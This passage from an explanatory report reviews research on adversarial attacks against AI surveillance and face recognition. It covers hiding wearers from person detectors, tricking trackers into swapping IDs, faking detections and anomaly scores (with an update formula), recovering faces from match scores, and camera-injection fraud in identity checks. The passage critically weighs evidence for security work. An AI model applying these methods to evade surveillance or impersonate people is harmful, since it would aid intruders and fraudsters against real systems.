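The 2022 texture worked as well as AdvSerial on a person standing still, but AdvSerial worked much better on people in motion. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of detector, since the researchers probably used the 2022 texture in its released form, which was designed for YOLOv2.

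The walking results matter most for an intruder. At the camera's 25 frames a second, a detection rate of 36% averages nine detections a second. An alarm that needs several detections in a row might not go off, but a system that counts detections over a few seconds would register plenty of them.

Lighting also made a large difference. In a simulation with a steep camera angle, the pattern built for YOLOv5 hid the wearer in 35% of images on a sunny day and 67% on a clear night. But the detector missed the person in 31% of the night images even without an attack, so darkness accounts for much of the higher figure.

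Patterns built to fool one detector worked unevenly on others, so an attacker who guesses the wrong detector could gain very little. When the researchers tested a pattern built on YOLOv2 against newer models, YOLOv8n still found 64% of people and YOLOv12n, released in 2025, found 92%. The paper's two results for Faster R-CNN are hard to reconcile. A YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer 79% of the time in one test, but the transfer rate from YOLO models was 30% or less in another.

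Designing an attack against several public models at once can make it more likely to work on an unfamiliar system, as it did with commercial vision-language models. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, used this approach against face detection, the step that finds a face before any software tries to identify it. They mapped the parts of an image that public face detectors rely on most, and designed small cheek patches to shift the detectors' focus away from the face. They tested the patches on 17 participants with four phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera whose software they knew nothing about, and report that the patches disabled face detection on these systems. This would keep a face from being compared with a watchlist, but a person detector could still find the body.

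### How a tracker follows someone through missed frames

A tracker can keep following a person's path even when the detector misses the person many times. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes how most trackers work. For each new frame, the tracker predicts a box for each person it is following, assuming that they keep moving as before. It then compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, mainly by how much they overlap, though some trackers also compare people's appearance. The tracker pairs predictions with detections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and each detection takes the ID number of the path it matches.

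If the detector misses someone for a few frames, the tracker can continue the predicted path and reconnect it when the detector next draws a box near the predicted position. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack on the detector must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames (two seconds of video at 30 frames a second) to affect a tracker that follows several objects.

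An attack with a high success rate may still not be enough to keep a person hidden. If it hides someone in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the probability that the detector misses them in 60 consecutive frames is 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 550. In practice misses cluster, because someone who stands still looks much the same from one frame to the next, so long runs of misses are more likely than this estimate.

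Huang and colleagues aimed to create such clusters. At a simulated road junction, their pattern typically hid a person from YOLOv2 for about 11 frames in a row, and for 29 at most. They also tested four trackers, apparently on simulated footage too. Their measure of tracking failure rose from 8% to 89% for ByteTrack and from 8% to 57% for DeepSORT, which both depend heavily on the detector. It rose less for QDTrack, from 15% to 29%, because QDTrack makes more use of appearance. It rose only from 5% to 6% for SiamRPN++, because that tracker searches each frame for a stored image of the person and doesn't need a detector.

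The ByteTrack result suggests that the 98% requirement doesn't apply to every tracker. But the experiments did not include systems that look for suspicious gaps in a person's path, or systems that combine several cameras, where someone who disappears from one camera may still be visible to the next.

### Lost tracks, swapped identities and false tracks

Other attacks target the links between detections. In a hijacking attack, a pattern shifts the box around a person slightly opposite to their movement. The tracker's prediction drifts with the false box until the tracker loses the person and gives them a new ID. Wang and colleagues note that the original version of this attack worked only in digital video with a single tracked object. A later version projected a pattern onto a real scene, but it needed darkness and a tracker that follows one object at a time.

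An identity-switching attack alters the video as two pedestrians cross paths, so that the tracker gives one of them the wrong ID. Another method erases the real bounding box around a person and surrounds the person with false boxes, each starting a false track. When the real box returns, the tracker connects it to one of the false tracks and loses the person's history. Both methods require the attacker to edit the video itself, and the false-track method failed against trackers that compare appearance.

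Wang and colleagues developed an attack that requires no changes to the image. The attacker walks close to another person and abruptly changes speed, so that the box the tracker predicts for the attacker falls on the other person. The invented numbers below show how this can swap the two people's IDs. Each number measures the mismatch between a predicted box and a detected one, from 0 for perfect overlap to 1 for no overlap.

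| Situation | Total mismatch with correct IDs | Total mismatch with swapped IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Both people walk steadily | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| The attacker suddenly changes speed | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |

The tracker picks the smaller total, so in the second case it swaps the two people's ID numbers. Guards following the attacker by ID number would then be following a bystander.

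In 100 simulated runs of a pedestrian surveillance scene, software controlled the attacker's every step to make the tracker swap two people's IDs. This worked every time on SORT, the tracker the software was built for. The same movements worked 74% to 93% of the time on five other trackers. These figures are for perfect detections and two people who look identical.

Real people succeeded much less often. Members of the research team tried two simplified manoeuvres below a rooftop camera, 40 times each, without seeing the tracker's output. They counted an attempt as a success if either person's ID moved to the other. When the two people wore similar clothes, the success rate ranged from 0% on StrongSORT to 45% on Deep OC-SORT. When they wore different clothes, the rate on Deep OC-SORT fell to 23%, and the highest rate on any tracker was 33%.

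Trackers also swap people's IDs without an attacker. Deep OC-SORT did so in 14% of ordinary crossings between similarly dressed people at the rooftop site. DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance, did so in 35% to 40% of such crossings across the study's real-world settings. A swapped ID is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate attack.

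## Can an attacker make the system report a threat that is not there?

An attacker can make an AI model report something that is not there. In published experiments, a detector reported stop signs on an office wall that had only stickers on it, and tiny changes to surveillance footage made a model give quiet scenes higher anomaly scores than crimes. But the stickers imitated road signs rather than people or weapons, and the changes to the footage were digital. None of these studies measured how many false alerts an attacker could cause in an hour, which is what an operator would most need to know.

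### Raising a score instead of lowering it

To fake a knife, an attacker has to make a harmless object, or an empty patch of wall, score above the alert threshold. The gradient methods used to hide a knife also work for this, because the attacker only has to reverse the direction of each step. If a phone scores 0.55 as a weapon and the threshold is 0.7, the attacker has to raise the score by at least 0.15.

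The two goals also differ in how many of a detector's boxes the attacker has to control. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLOv2, which divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and considers five possible boxes in each cell, or 1,805 in total. For each box, the detector multiplies its confidence that the box contains an object by the probability of the most likely class, and discards the box if the result is too low.

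To create a false stop sign, an attacker needs only one box to pass the detector's cut-off, whereas hiding a real sign requires lowering the "stop sign" probability in every box. Eykholt and colleagues used software that first raised a box's confidence to 0.2, then raised the probability of "stop sign" in that box. With a cut-off of 0.1, a probability just over 0.5 was enough, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

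Distance and bad light favour hiding an object over creating one, although creating one sounds easier. They leave the detector with less evidence of a real object, which helps an attacker hide it. A fake object has no real shape behind it, so all the evidence has to come from a pattern that the same conditions blur. The fake may also have to last for several frames, as it would with Dumitru and Spînu's fire detector.

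### Stickers and logos that detectors take for road signs

Eykholt and colleagues printed their pattern as a sticker and put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Using several copies probably helped, since the detector could mistake any one of them for a stop sign.

The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on creating signs than on hiding them. They filmed from no more than 10 feet (3 metres) away. The sticker's success varied with its size, its surroundings and the camera's movement, probably because the researchers had optimised it for fewer simulated viewing conditions.

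An odd sticker can also give the attacker away once someone looks for the cause of the false alert. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) tried to avoid this by making images that look like ordinary company logos to people but like road signs to a detector. They used a generative model that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a logo. Their software adjusted the numbers, rather than the picture's pixels, until the detector reported a road sign. A penalty kept the numbers close to the kind the model had learned from, so the picture still looked like a logo.

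The search succeeded within its 2,000-step limit in 67% and 76% of attempts against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but in only 5% against SSD MobileNet, a smaller and faster detector. Between 17% and 64% of the logos also fooled a detector other than the one they were made for.

The researchers then printed nine logos, each 20 cm wide, and photographed them from six positions. The two Faster R-CNN detectors reported a sign in 34 of the 36 photographs of logos made for them. SSD MobileNet did so in eight of its 18, three times with a confidence below 50%. None of the detectors reported a sign in photographs of two ordinary logos, so the effect came from the optimisation and not from logos in general.

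This was a small test with still photographs from one phone. The method doesn't depend on road signs, and an attacker could run the same search for "person" or "gun", but Kotuliak and colleagues did not try this. If it worked, a guard who found a normal-looking logo on the side of a van would have little reason to suspect an attack, and might blame the alert on a faulty camera.

### Making ordinary footage look abnormal

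Anomaly scorers offer an attacker a different target, because they don't look for any particular object. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, attacked seven existing scorers and then built one that resists the attack. Developers train these models on videos that carry a single label, "normal" or "abnormal", but the finished models give every frame its own score. The attack is a version of projected gradient descent that follows the anomaly scores instead of the loss:

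V₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Vₜ + Y · α · sign(∇ᵥ S(Vₜ))

Here Vₜ is the video after t steps, S(Vₜ) is the anomaly scores of its frames, and α is the step size. Y is +1 for a normal frame and −1 for an abnormal one, so each step raises the scores of normal frames and lowers those of abnormal ones. The researchers took 1,000 steps per video and kept every pixel within ε = 0.5/255 of its original value, which is half of one brightness level.

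They tested the attack on five public collections, including UCF-Crime, which contains real surveillance footage of crimes, accidents and ordinary activity. On half of UCF-Crime, the attack lowered the AUROC of a model called VAD-CLIP from 88.0% to 8.2%. None of the seven models scored above 12.1% under attack on any collection.

Tiny changes add up here as they did in the simple threat detector described earlier, but a segment of 16 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, holds about 2.4 million colour values instead of 10,000.

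An AUROC of 8.2% means that the normal frame scored higher than the abnormal one in about 92% of pairs. A model that scored frames at random would have an AUROC of about 50%. A figure far below 50% means that the scores still separate normal frames from abnormal ones, but in the wrong order. An operator who knew this could recover most of the accuracy by reversing the scores, but could not tell from the scores alone that they were in the wrong order.

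You can't tell from a reversed ranking how many false alerts the attack caused. The invented scores below show three possible attacks on the same four frames, with an alert threshold of 0.5.

| | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal frame 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Abnormal frame 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Normal frame 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
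| Normal frame 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alerts | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Missed detections | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three attacks reduce AUROC to 0%, but attack B causes no false alerts and attack C causes only false alerts. Nafez and colleagues report AUROC without a separate false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from their results which of the three their attack resembled. Their update rule perturbs both normal and anomalous frames, so the attack most likely caused a mixture of false alerts and missed threats, as attack A does.

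AUROC can also understate the danger of a false alert. In many of these models, a video's score is the highest score of any of its segments. An attack on that score changes little else, because the gradient passes only through the highest-scoring segment. Nafez and colleagues compared this attack with one on every frame, using their own undefended model and allowing changes of up to two brightness steps. On the abnormal videos of three collections, attacking only the highest score left AUROC between 45% and 51%, while attacking every frame reduced it to less than 1%. But an attacker who wants to send guards to the wrong place may need to push only one segment above the alert threshold, which would hardly affect an average over all the frames.

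The study also tested a more literal kind of false alert on two further systems, Holmes-VAU and LAVAD, which use language models to describe footage. The researchers optimised the perturbation to make the systems describe a collision between two cars in normal videos and state that nothing was wrong in abnormal ones. On UCF-Crime, AUROC fell from 88.9% to 14.2% for Holmes-VAU and from 80.3% to 18.7% for LAVAD. The paper does not report how many normal videos were described as showing a car accident.

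All of these attacks require white-box access to the model and control of the video stream between the camera and the model. The researchers had each complete recording and could adjust it 1,000 times, whereas an attacker on a live feed would have a fraction of a second per frame. An ordinary video file stores brightness in whole steps, so saving the altered footage would erase or distort changes of half a step. An attacker using the main attack exactly as tested would therefore have to alter the pixel values after the software decoded the video and before the model received them. Changes of two full steps could survive saving, though compression might remove some of them.

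An attacker with that much access to a system might find it simpler to replay old footage or send a false alert directly. The results are therefore better evidence of how fragile the models are than of what an intruder is likely to do.

### What the FrameShield defence costs

Developers usually make a model more robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. This is difficult for anomaly scorers because attacking every frame requires a correct label for every frame, and each training video has only one label for the whole video.

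Nafez and colleagues obtained frame labels in two ways. First, they trained an ordinary version of their model and used its scores to label segments of the abnormal videos, although some of these labels were wrong. Second, they made artificial anomalies with exact labels. Their software selected a prominent region of a normal video, distorted it heavily and moved it along a curved path over the following frames. They then trained their model on both kinds of video while attacking each one in ten steps.

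The table gives the resulting AUROC on UCF-Crime.

| Training method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 9.3% |
| Adversarial training with the model's own labels only | 83.1% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training with artificial anomalies only | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Adversarial training with both (FrameShield) | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| FrameShield with a formula that favours clean accuracy | 82.4% | 67.1% |

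FrameShield loses only 1.5 percentage points under attack, but without an attack it is 7.6 points worse than the ordinary version. It then puts 19.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12.2% for the ordinary version, an increase of more than half. An operator would get extra false alerts or missed events every day in return for protection against an attack that may never come. Without an attack, FrameShield was also 7 to 9 points worse than the ordinary version on three of the other collections, and 1.5 points worse on the smallest one.

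FrameShield can usually distinguish an abnormal video from a normal one, but it is little better than guessing at which moments within the video are abnormal. When the test includes only videos that contain an incident, its AUROC on UCF-Crime is 60.1% without an attack and 53.4% with one. A guard who has to find the incident in a long recording would get much less help than the overall figure suggests. The undefended models share this weakness, though VAD-CLIP did somewhat better, with 69.3% without an attack.

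The defended model did less well against stronger attacks. AutoAttack and A³, which are more elaborate, reduced its overall AUROC on UCF-Crime to about 72%. In another test, the researchers limited the total change to a video instead of the change to each pixel. At the highest limit they tried, AUROC fell to between 63% and 70% on three datasets.

Training against larger changes doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained with changes of one or two full brightness steps on ShanghaiTech, a collection of campus footage, the model's AUROC without an attack fell from 98.1% to 68.1% and 63.4% respectively, even though they had exact labels for every frame. The defence therefore works best against changes that an ordinary video file can't store accurately, and there is much less evidence that it would stop the larger ones that an attacker could save and send.

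Two black-box attacks, which estimated the gradient by querying the model, barely affected FrameShield, whose AUROC on UCF-Crime stayed above 79%. The researchers did not run these attacks on the undefended models, so the result doesn't show how much of that resistance came from the defence.

### Changing a few pixels

Another study, *Adversarial Attacks on Artificial Intelligence of Things-based Operational Technologies in Theme Parks*, attacked UCF-Crime footage without using the models' parameters. The researchers trained three small image classifiers to label single frames "normal" or "anomaly". They chose small models because a park might run them on cheap devices near the cameras.

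Their attack changes the colours of two or three pixels and alters another four to six by a method based on rearranging pixels. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, it tries again. The attack reduced the accuracy of the best classifier, EfficientNet-B0, from 87.45% to 61.23%. The other two fell from 83.17% to 59.12% and from 81.40% to 55.17%. An existing attack that changes only one pixel did much less damage, leaving EfficientNet-B0 at 82.01%.

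This attack also had a milder effect than the white-box attacks. It lowered EfficientNet-B0's AUROC from 87.3% to 61.9%, so the model still ranked most pairs of frames correctly. The attack on VAD-CLIP lowered AUROC to 8.2%. The models differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from having the parameters and changing every pixel.

Accuracy, like AUROC, has the drawback here of combining false alerts and missed detections in one number. The paper says that false alerts rose but gives no rate. Precision, the share of "anomaly" labels that are correct, fell from 88% to 62%, which could result from more false alerts, fewer correct detections, or both.

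The researchers did not test any theme park's system. They altered frames digitally, and an attacker would have to do the same, because a person standing in front of a camera cannot change six chosen pixels. Video compression might also smooth away such isolated changes. The classifiers judged each frame separately, so the tests do not show whether the attack would work on a system that requires several suspicious frames before sending an alert.

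### Flooding a system with false readings

An attacker may benefit from false alerts even if nobody believes any particular one, because a large number of them can hide a real event, fill a database with junk or slow the software down. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that someone could use their stickers this way, in a denial-of-service attack on road-sign detectors.

Licence-plate cameras are easy to trick into recording false readings. A plate reader looks for a region that resembles a plate, reads the characters and stores them with the time and place. In 2019, the security researcher and designer Kate Rose released Adversarial Fashion, a line of clothes covered in pictures of licence plates. Rose designed them so that a plate reader would record the printed numbers as passing cars.

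The clothes work differently from an adversarial patch. The software reads the characters correctly but wrongly treats them as a vehicle's plate. An attacker therefore doesn't need the model's parameters or any optimisation, and improving the software's reading accuracy would not help. An operator could instead check for a car around the plate, or look up the number in the vehicle register. The register check would not catch clothes carrying a real car's number, and the database would then place that car somewhere it had never been.

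One wearer would add few records compared with the traffic on a busy road, so flooding a database would take many people or a lot of walking past cameras. Printed plates are better suited to planting a few false records than to making a whole database useless.

A slowdown attack makes the detector do more work. Several candidate boxes usually surround the same object. Many detectors discard those with confidence scores below a cut-off, then compare the rest with one another and remove any that overlap a stronger box. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. There are at most 190 pairs to compare when 20 boxes remain, but about 1.6 million if a perturbation lifts all 1,805 of YOLOv2's boxes above the cut-off. Some later YOLO models consider more than 25,000 boxes per image, which could mean over 300 million pairs.

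*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack, which adds one fixed perturbation to every image. The perturbation creates many false candidate boxes but largely preserves the detections of real objects. The false boxes don't have to reach the alert threshold, so an operator might notice only that the system has become slower. On a live feed, the delay could make the software skip frames or send a real alert too late.

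Developers can limit the slowdown by capping the number of boxes the software compares. But if the software keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, an attacker could try to give false boxes higher scores than a real person's box, so that the cap excludes the real box and the system misses the person. False boxes that aren't removed can also start false tracks, which take more processing time.

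### Is it easier to fake a threat or to hide one?

The clearest comparison comes from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which tested stickers that hid a real stop sign and a 60 cm square poster that a detector mistook for one. The centre of the poster contained a pattern for short distances, and the whole poster formed a second pattern for long ones. The table gives the share of video frames in which each attack worked.

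| Test | Hiding a stop sign | Creating a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, indoors | 85% to 86% | 25% to 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues, from a moving car | 60% to 75% | 63% to 81% |
| Zhao and colleagues, transfer to Mask R-CNN outdoors | 9% | 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues, transfer to Mask R-CNN indoors | 50% | 2% |

With more effort, attackers could make the system detect an object that was not there about as reliably as they could hide a real one. The poster used to create false detections worked best near the camera, while the hiding stickers worked best farther away. On a cloudy day, the poster succeeded in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. In sunshine, reflections made it much less reliable beyond 15 metres. The stickers' average success rate rose from 70% at 10 to 15 metres to 89% at 20 to 25 metres.

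The results for Mask R-CNN, a detector the researchers had not used to make the patterns, suggest that a detector's sensitivity matters too. Zhao and colleagues think Mask R-CNN had learned to recognise stop signs so readily that it was hard to hide a real one from it and easy to make it detect a fake. An operator setting an alert threshold makes the same trade-off between missed threats and false alerts. The reversal indoors fits their finding that detectors rely partly on the background and recognise stop signs more readily outdoors, where the signs usually are. The same effect might make detectors more likely to report a fake person in a corridor, since corridors often have people in them.

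For surveillance, however, the evidence that attackers can hide a person is much stronger than the evidence that they can create a false detection. Researchers have filmed people in adversarial clothing with real surveillance cameras and counted the images in which the detector missed the wearer. This report has no comparable test of a poster that makes a security camera report an intruder or a gun. Zhao and colleagues list a person among the false objects they created, but their measurements are for stop signs.

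Studies of hiding also tend to measure the harm more directly. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, computed a single faint pattern for each clip from a fixed camera and added it digitally to every frame. The number of detection boxes fell to 6% of the original in one surveillance collection and to 19% in footage from a street camera. Their measure could also count false detections, because it would rise above 100% if an attack added more boxes than it removed, but they designed their attack only to remove boxes. A fixed pattern that added boxes would be more practical than the attack on VAD-CLIP, because the attacker wouldn't have to recalculate it for each frame.

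Accidents, such as the alert over a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School, provide the best evidence that deployed systems can report weapons that don't exist. They don't show that an attacker could cause such an alert at a chosen time and place. To test that, researchers would have to run a system on ordinary footage at its normal threshold and count the alerts with and without the attack.

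## Can a fooled face recognition system admit the wrong person?

To admit an attacker, the software has to mistake them for someone who is allowed in, often one particular person, which is a more specific error than missing a face or raising a false alarm. Researchers have caused this error in the laboratory with projected light and reflections, mostly against open models set to accept fairly weak matches. Criminals have got into a real government system with a fake video, but no published account of the case mentions an adversarial perturbation.

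### How a face match works

Developers usually scale every face embedding to length 1. The software then compares two faces by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. If embeddings had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would give −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which is typical of two strangers.

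The system accepts two faces as a match if their similarity is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass this threshold by chance. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that NIST's benchmark for one-to-one matching uses a rate of one in a million. They estimate that a version of ArcFace, a widely used open model, reaches that rate at a similarity of about 0.54. Amazon's Rekognition instead reports a confidence score from 0 to 100, using an unpublished formula. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for police work.

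A phone or a bank login confirms one claimed identity, so the software makes a single comparison. A door that opens for any employee, without a card or a code, has to search the whole staff list, and every name on it is another chance of error. If the false match rate is f and the list holds N people, a stranger's chance of matching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With a false match rate of one in a million and 10,000 enrolled faces, this is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%.

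| Enrolled faces | False match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirming a claimed identity) | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

If each search has a 1% chance of a false match and a hundred strangers try the same door, there is a 63% chance that it opens for at least one of them. The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but relatives look alike, and some faces resemble many others.

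Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, exploited that unevenness by computing "master faces", images each designed to match as many people as possible. The attacker they assume knows nothing about the enrolled person and sees only "accept" or "reject", but can buy access to the same commercial matching service that the target system uses. Within 30 attempts, master faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as ordinary strangers' faces. The absolute risk stayed low. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, 30 attempts with ordinary faces succeed about 0.03% of the time, so even the largest increase would leave the attacker's chance of success below 0.3%.

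### Why it is easier to avoid recognition than to impersonate someone

Suppose the threshold is 0.54, and an attacker's face scores 0.75 against their own photo on file and 0.05 against their manager's. To avoid recognition, the attacker has to lower the 0.75 by just over 0.21, which they can do by moving the embedding far enough in any direction away from the one on file. To pass as the manager, they have to raise the 0.05 by at least 0.49, which requires moving the embedding towards the manager's. A stricter threshold of 0.70 would make impersonation even harder, but the attacker could then avoid recognition by lowering their own score by just over 0.05.

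Fairly crude changes can defeat face recognition. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey pattern for the forehead and filmed ten people wearing it as they walked towards a camera. ArcFace, the model they had used to design the pattern, misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, an older model, did so in 92% to 99%. In digital tests, when the researchers pasted a strip of another person's forehead onto the face, FaceNet failed 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%, so much of FaceNet's weakness had little to do with optimising the pattern.

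A commercial product resisted attack somewhat better. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers hold a phone displaying a pattern near their mouths. The best pattern stopped an unnamed face recognition camera from identifying them in 56% of trials, while older patterns worked in 24% to 28%. This might help someone on a watchlist avoid being identified, but at a locked door it would only keep an authorised person out.

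In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames covered in a computed pattern that could make a face recognition system fail to identify the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, credit the frames with establishing physical attacks on face recognition as a field. Glasses cover little of the face, so other researchers moved on to hats, stickers and fabric masks, which have more room for a pattern.

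An infrared light attack from 2018 succeeded more than 70% of the time in a test on a photo collection, but only for attackers who already looked somewhat like their target, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers develop LED projection attack causing false positives with facial recognition*. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) concludes that most infrared methods are better suited to avoiding recognition than to impersonation.

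### Physical impersonation in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent success rate comes from a portable projector, tested in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers projected computed patterns onto five people and five dummy heads or masks in an office with fixed lighting, took three photos of each, and kept the best score. Nearly all the attacks succeeded against three open models, ArcFace, FaceNet and MobileFace, even when the researchers had built the pattern on a different model.

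But the thresholds were low. For ArcFace, Jiang and colleagues used 0.28, the value that gives the best overall accuracy on a standard photo collection. Patterns built on ArcFace itself gave real people an average similarity of 0.67 to the target, which is above the threshold of 0.54 that Kim and colleagues estimated for a false match rate of one in a million. Patterns built on the other two models averaged only 0.46 and 0.47 on ArcFace, so most of them would probably fail at that stricter threshold. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of ArcFace.

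Jiang and colleagues also submitted ten of their photos to three commercial services. The average confidence was about 70% on Face++, 81% on Baidu and 46% on Tencent. They don't report how many of the ten would have passed each company's threshold, so these averages aren't success rates.

A newer attack uses a Victorian stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden picture, making it seem to float in front of the audience. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used the glass to lay a reflection of the target's face over the attacker's. It tested 100 attackers on five open face matchers, each set to a lenient false match rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times as high as one in a million.

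Even then, the matcher that was easiest to fool accepted the attacker as the chosen target in only 7.26% of frames, and two of the five matchers never did. But an attacker needs only one accepted frame, and the easiest matcher to fool accepted at least one in 27 of the 100 videos. The paper's headline success rate of 32.75% comes from ArcFace at a false match rate of 5%, and most of those matches were with a third person whose face wasn't used in the attack. Such a match could open a door that admits anyone on a staff list, but not a chosen person's bank account. At such a lenient setting, a stranger would also match somebody on a list of 100 quite often by chance.

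Tests on products in use are less detailed. Wei, Yu and Zhao's survey reports that 3D-printed face attachments introduced in 2023 got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access control systems, but it gives no success rates. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which staff of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, used physical countermeasures against a commercial face identification service to make it return a wrong identity of their choice.

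### Working out a face from its scores

A digital attack has been far more successful at strict thresholds. Kim and colleagues assumed that an attacker can submit face images to a matching service and receive a confidence score for each one's match to the enrolled person. They sent 100 carefully chosen images per target. Each score roughly indicates how far the target's embedding is from that of a known face, so an attacker can combine the scores to estimate the target's embedding.

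The researchers did the calculation in the embedding space of an open model. This works because good face recognition models arrange faces in similar ways, even when built by different companies. A second network then generated a face with the estimated embedding. On one photo collection, 92.8% of these faces passed Rekognition's strict threshold of 99. When the researchers repeated an earlier attack with the same number of queries, 0.33% passed.

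The generated faces didn't look much like their targets to people, yet some received higher match scores than a second genuine photo of the target. A guard comparing a generated face with the target's photo might therefore notice a mismatch that the software missed.

Kim and colleagues submitted every face as a file and did not try to show one to a camera. Their attack also requires seeing the scores, which a door or login screen does not need to display. An operator can hide the scores to block outsiders, but a developer or another insider may still see them. Success also depends on the model. Against one experimental model designed to arrange faces differently from public models, the attack worked only 0.13% of the time at a false match rate of one in a million.

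### False faces and false video in remote identity checks

Banks, government services and some online age-check services ask people to prove their identity from home. Typically, the user photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. The software compares the face in the video with the photo on the document and runs a liveness check on the video.

A presentation attack with a printed photo, a screen or a mask can leave signs in the recording, such as a paper edge, a screen's pixels or fabric where there should be skin. An injection attack avoids these signs because the attacker replaces the live feed in software, as Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains. A common tool is a virtual camera, a program that plays a video of the user's choice and that other software treats as a real camera. The attacker then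 doesn't have to worry about lighting, printing or viewing angle.

The best-known fraud of this kind began in China in 2018. MITRE lists it as a "camera hijack" in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, says the attackers used a virtual camera app to show a generated video to the face recognition service that verified users of a local government's tax system. The service accepted the video as live footage of the victim, which allowed the two attackers, who had set up a shell company, to send invoices to supposed clients through the tax system.

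South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* adds that the group used high-definition photographs and manipulated personal information bought on an online black market. The newspaper values the fake invoices at US$76.2 million, but this is the amount written on them, and the fraudsters may have earned much less. PromptRiskDB says that the pair collected $77 million, and MITRE (2023) refers to losses of more than $77 million. Both figures probably come from the invoice total.

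MITRE calls the case an "adversarial attack", but none of these accounts describes a computed perturbation. The attackers had little need for one, because a video made from the victim's photograph shows the victim's face and so should match the picture on file. The matcher correctly identified the face, but the system failed by accepting a video as a living person.

Face-swap software has since made such videos much easier to produce. In *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, Mitchell (2025) reports that staff at iProov, a biometric security company, used the software with a virtual camera to complete an identity check under a false name in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

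### What liveness and injection tests measure

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, distinguishes two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of false faces that a liveness check accepts as real. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of real users that it rejects as fake. Lowering one rate raises the other, as with an alert threshold. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, the value at which the two are the same.

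Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, used these measures to test a cheap disguise. They ordered 28 stretchy nylon masks, each printed with a person's face, from a seller on Etsy. An iPhone recorded volunteers wearing the masks over their faces and on the backs of their heads. The researchers then tested five published liveness detectors that had not been trained on nylon masks.

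| Detector | Equal error rate, mask on face | Equal error rate, mask on back of head | Real users rejected when 5% of masks on faces get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% | 16.5% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% | 32.6% |

The best detector would be tolerable in a banking app, while the worst would turn away a third of honest customers and still accept one in twenty mask images. Each figure is an average over four versions of a detector, each trained on a different combination of data, and GACD's results varied greatly between versions. The figures cover only the liveness decision, not how often a face matcher would match the wearer to the person printed on the mask.

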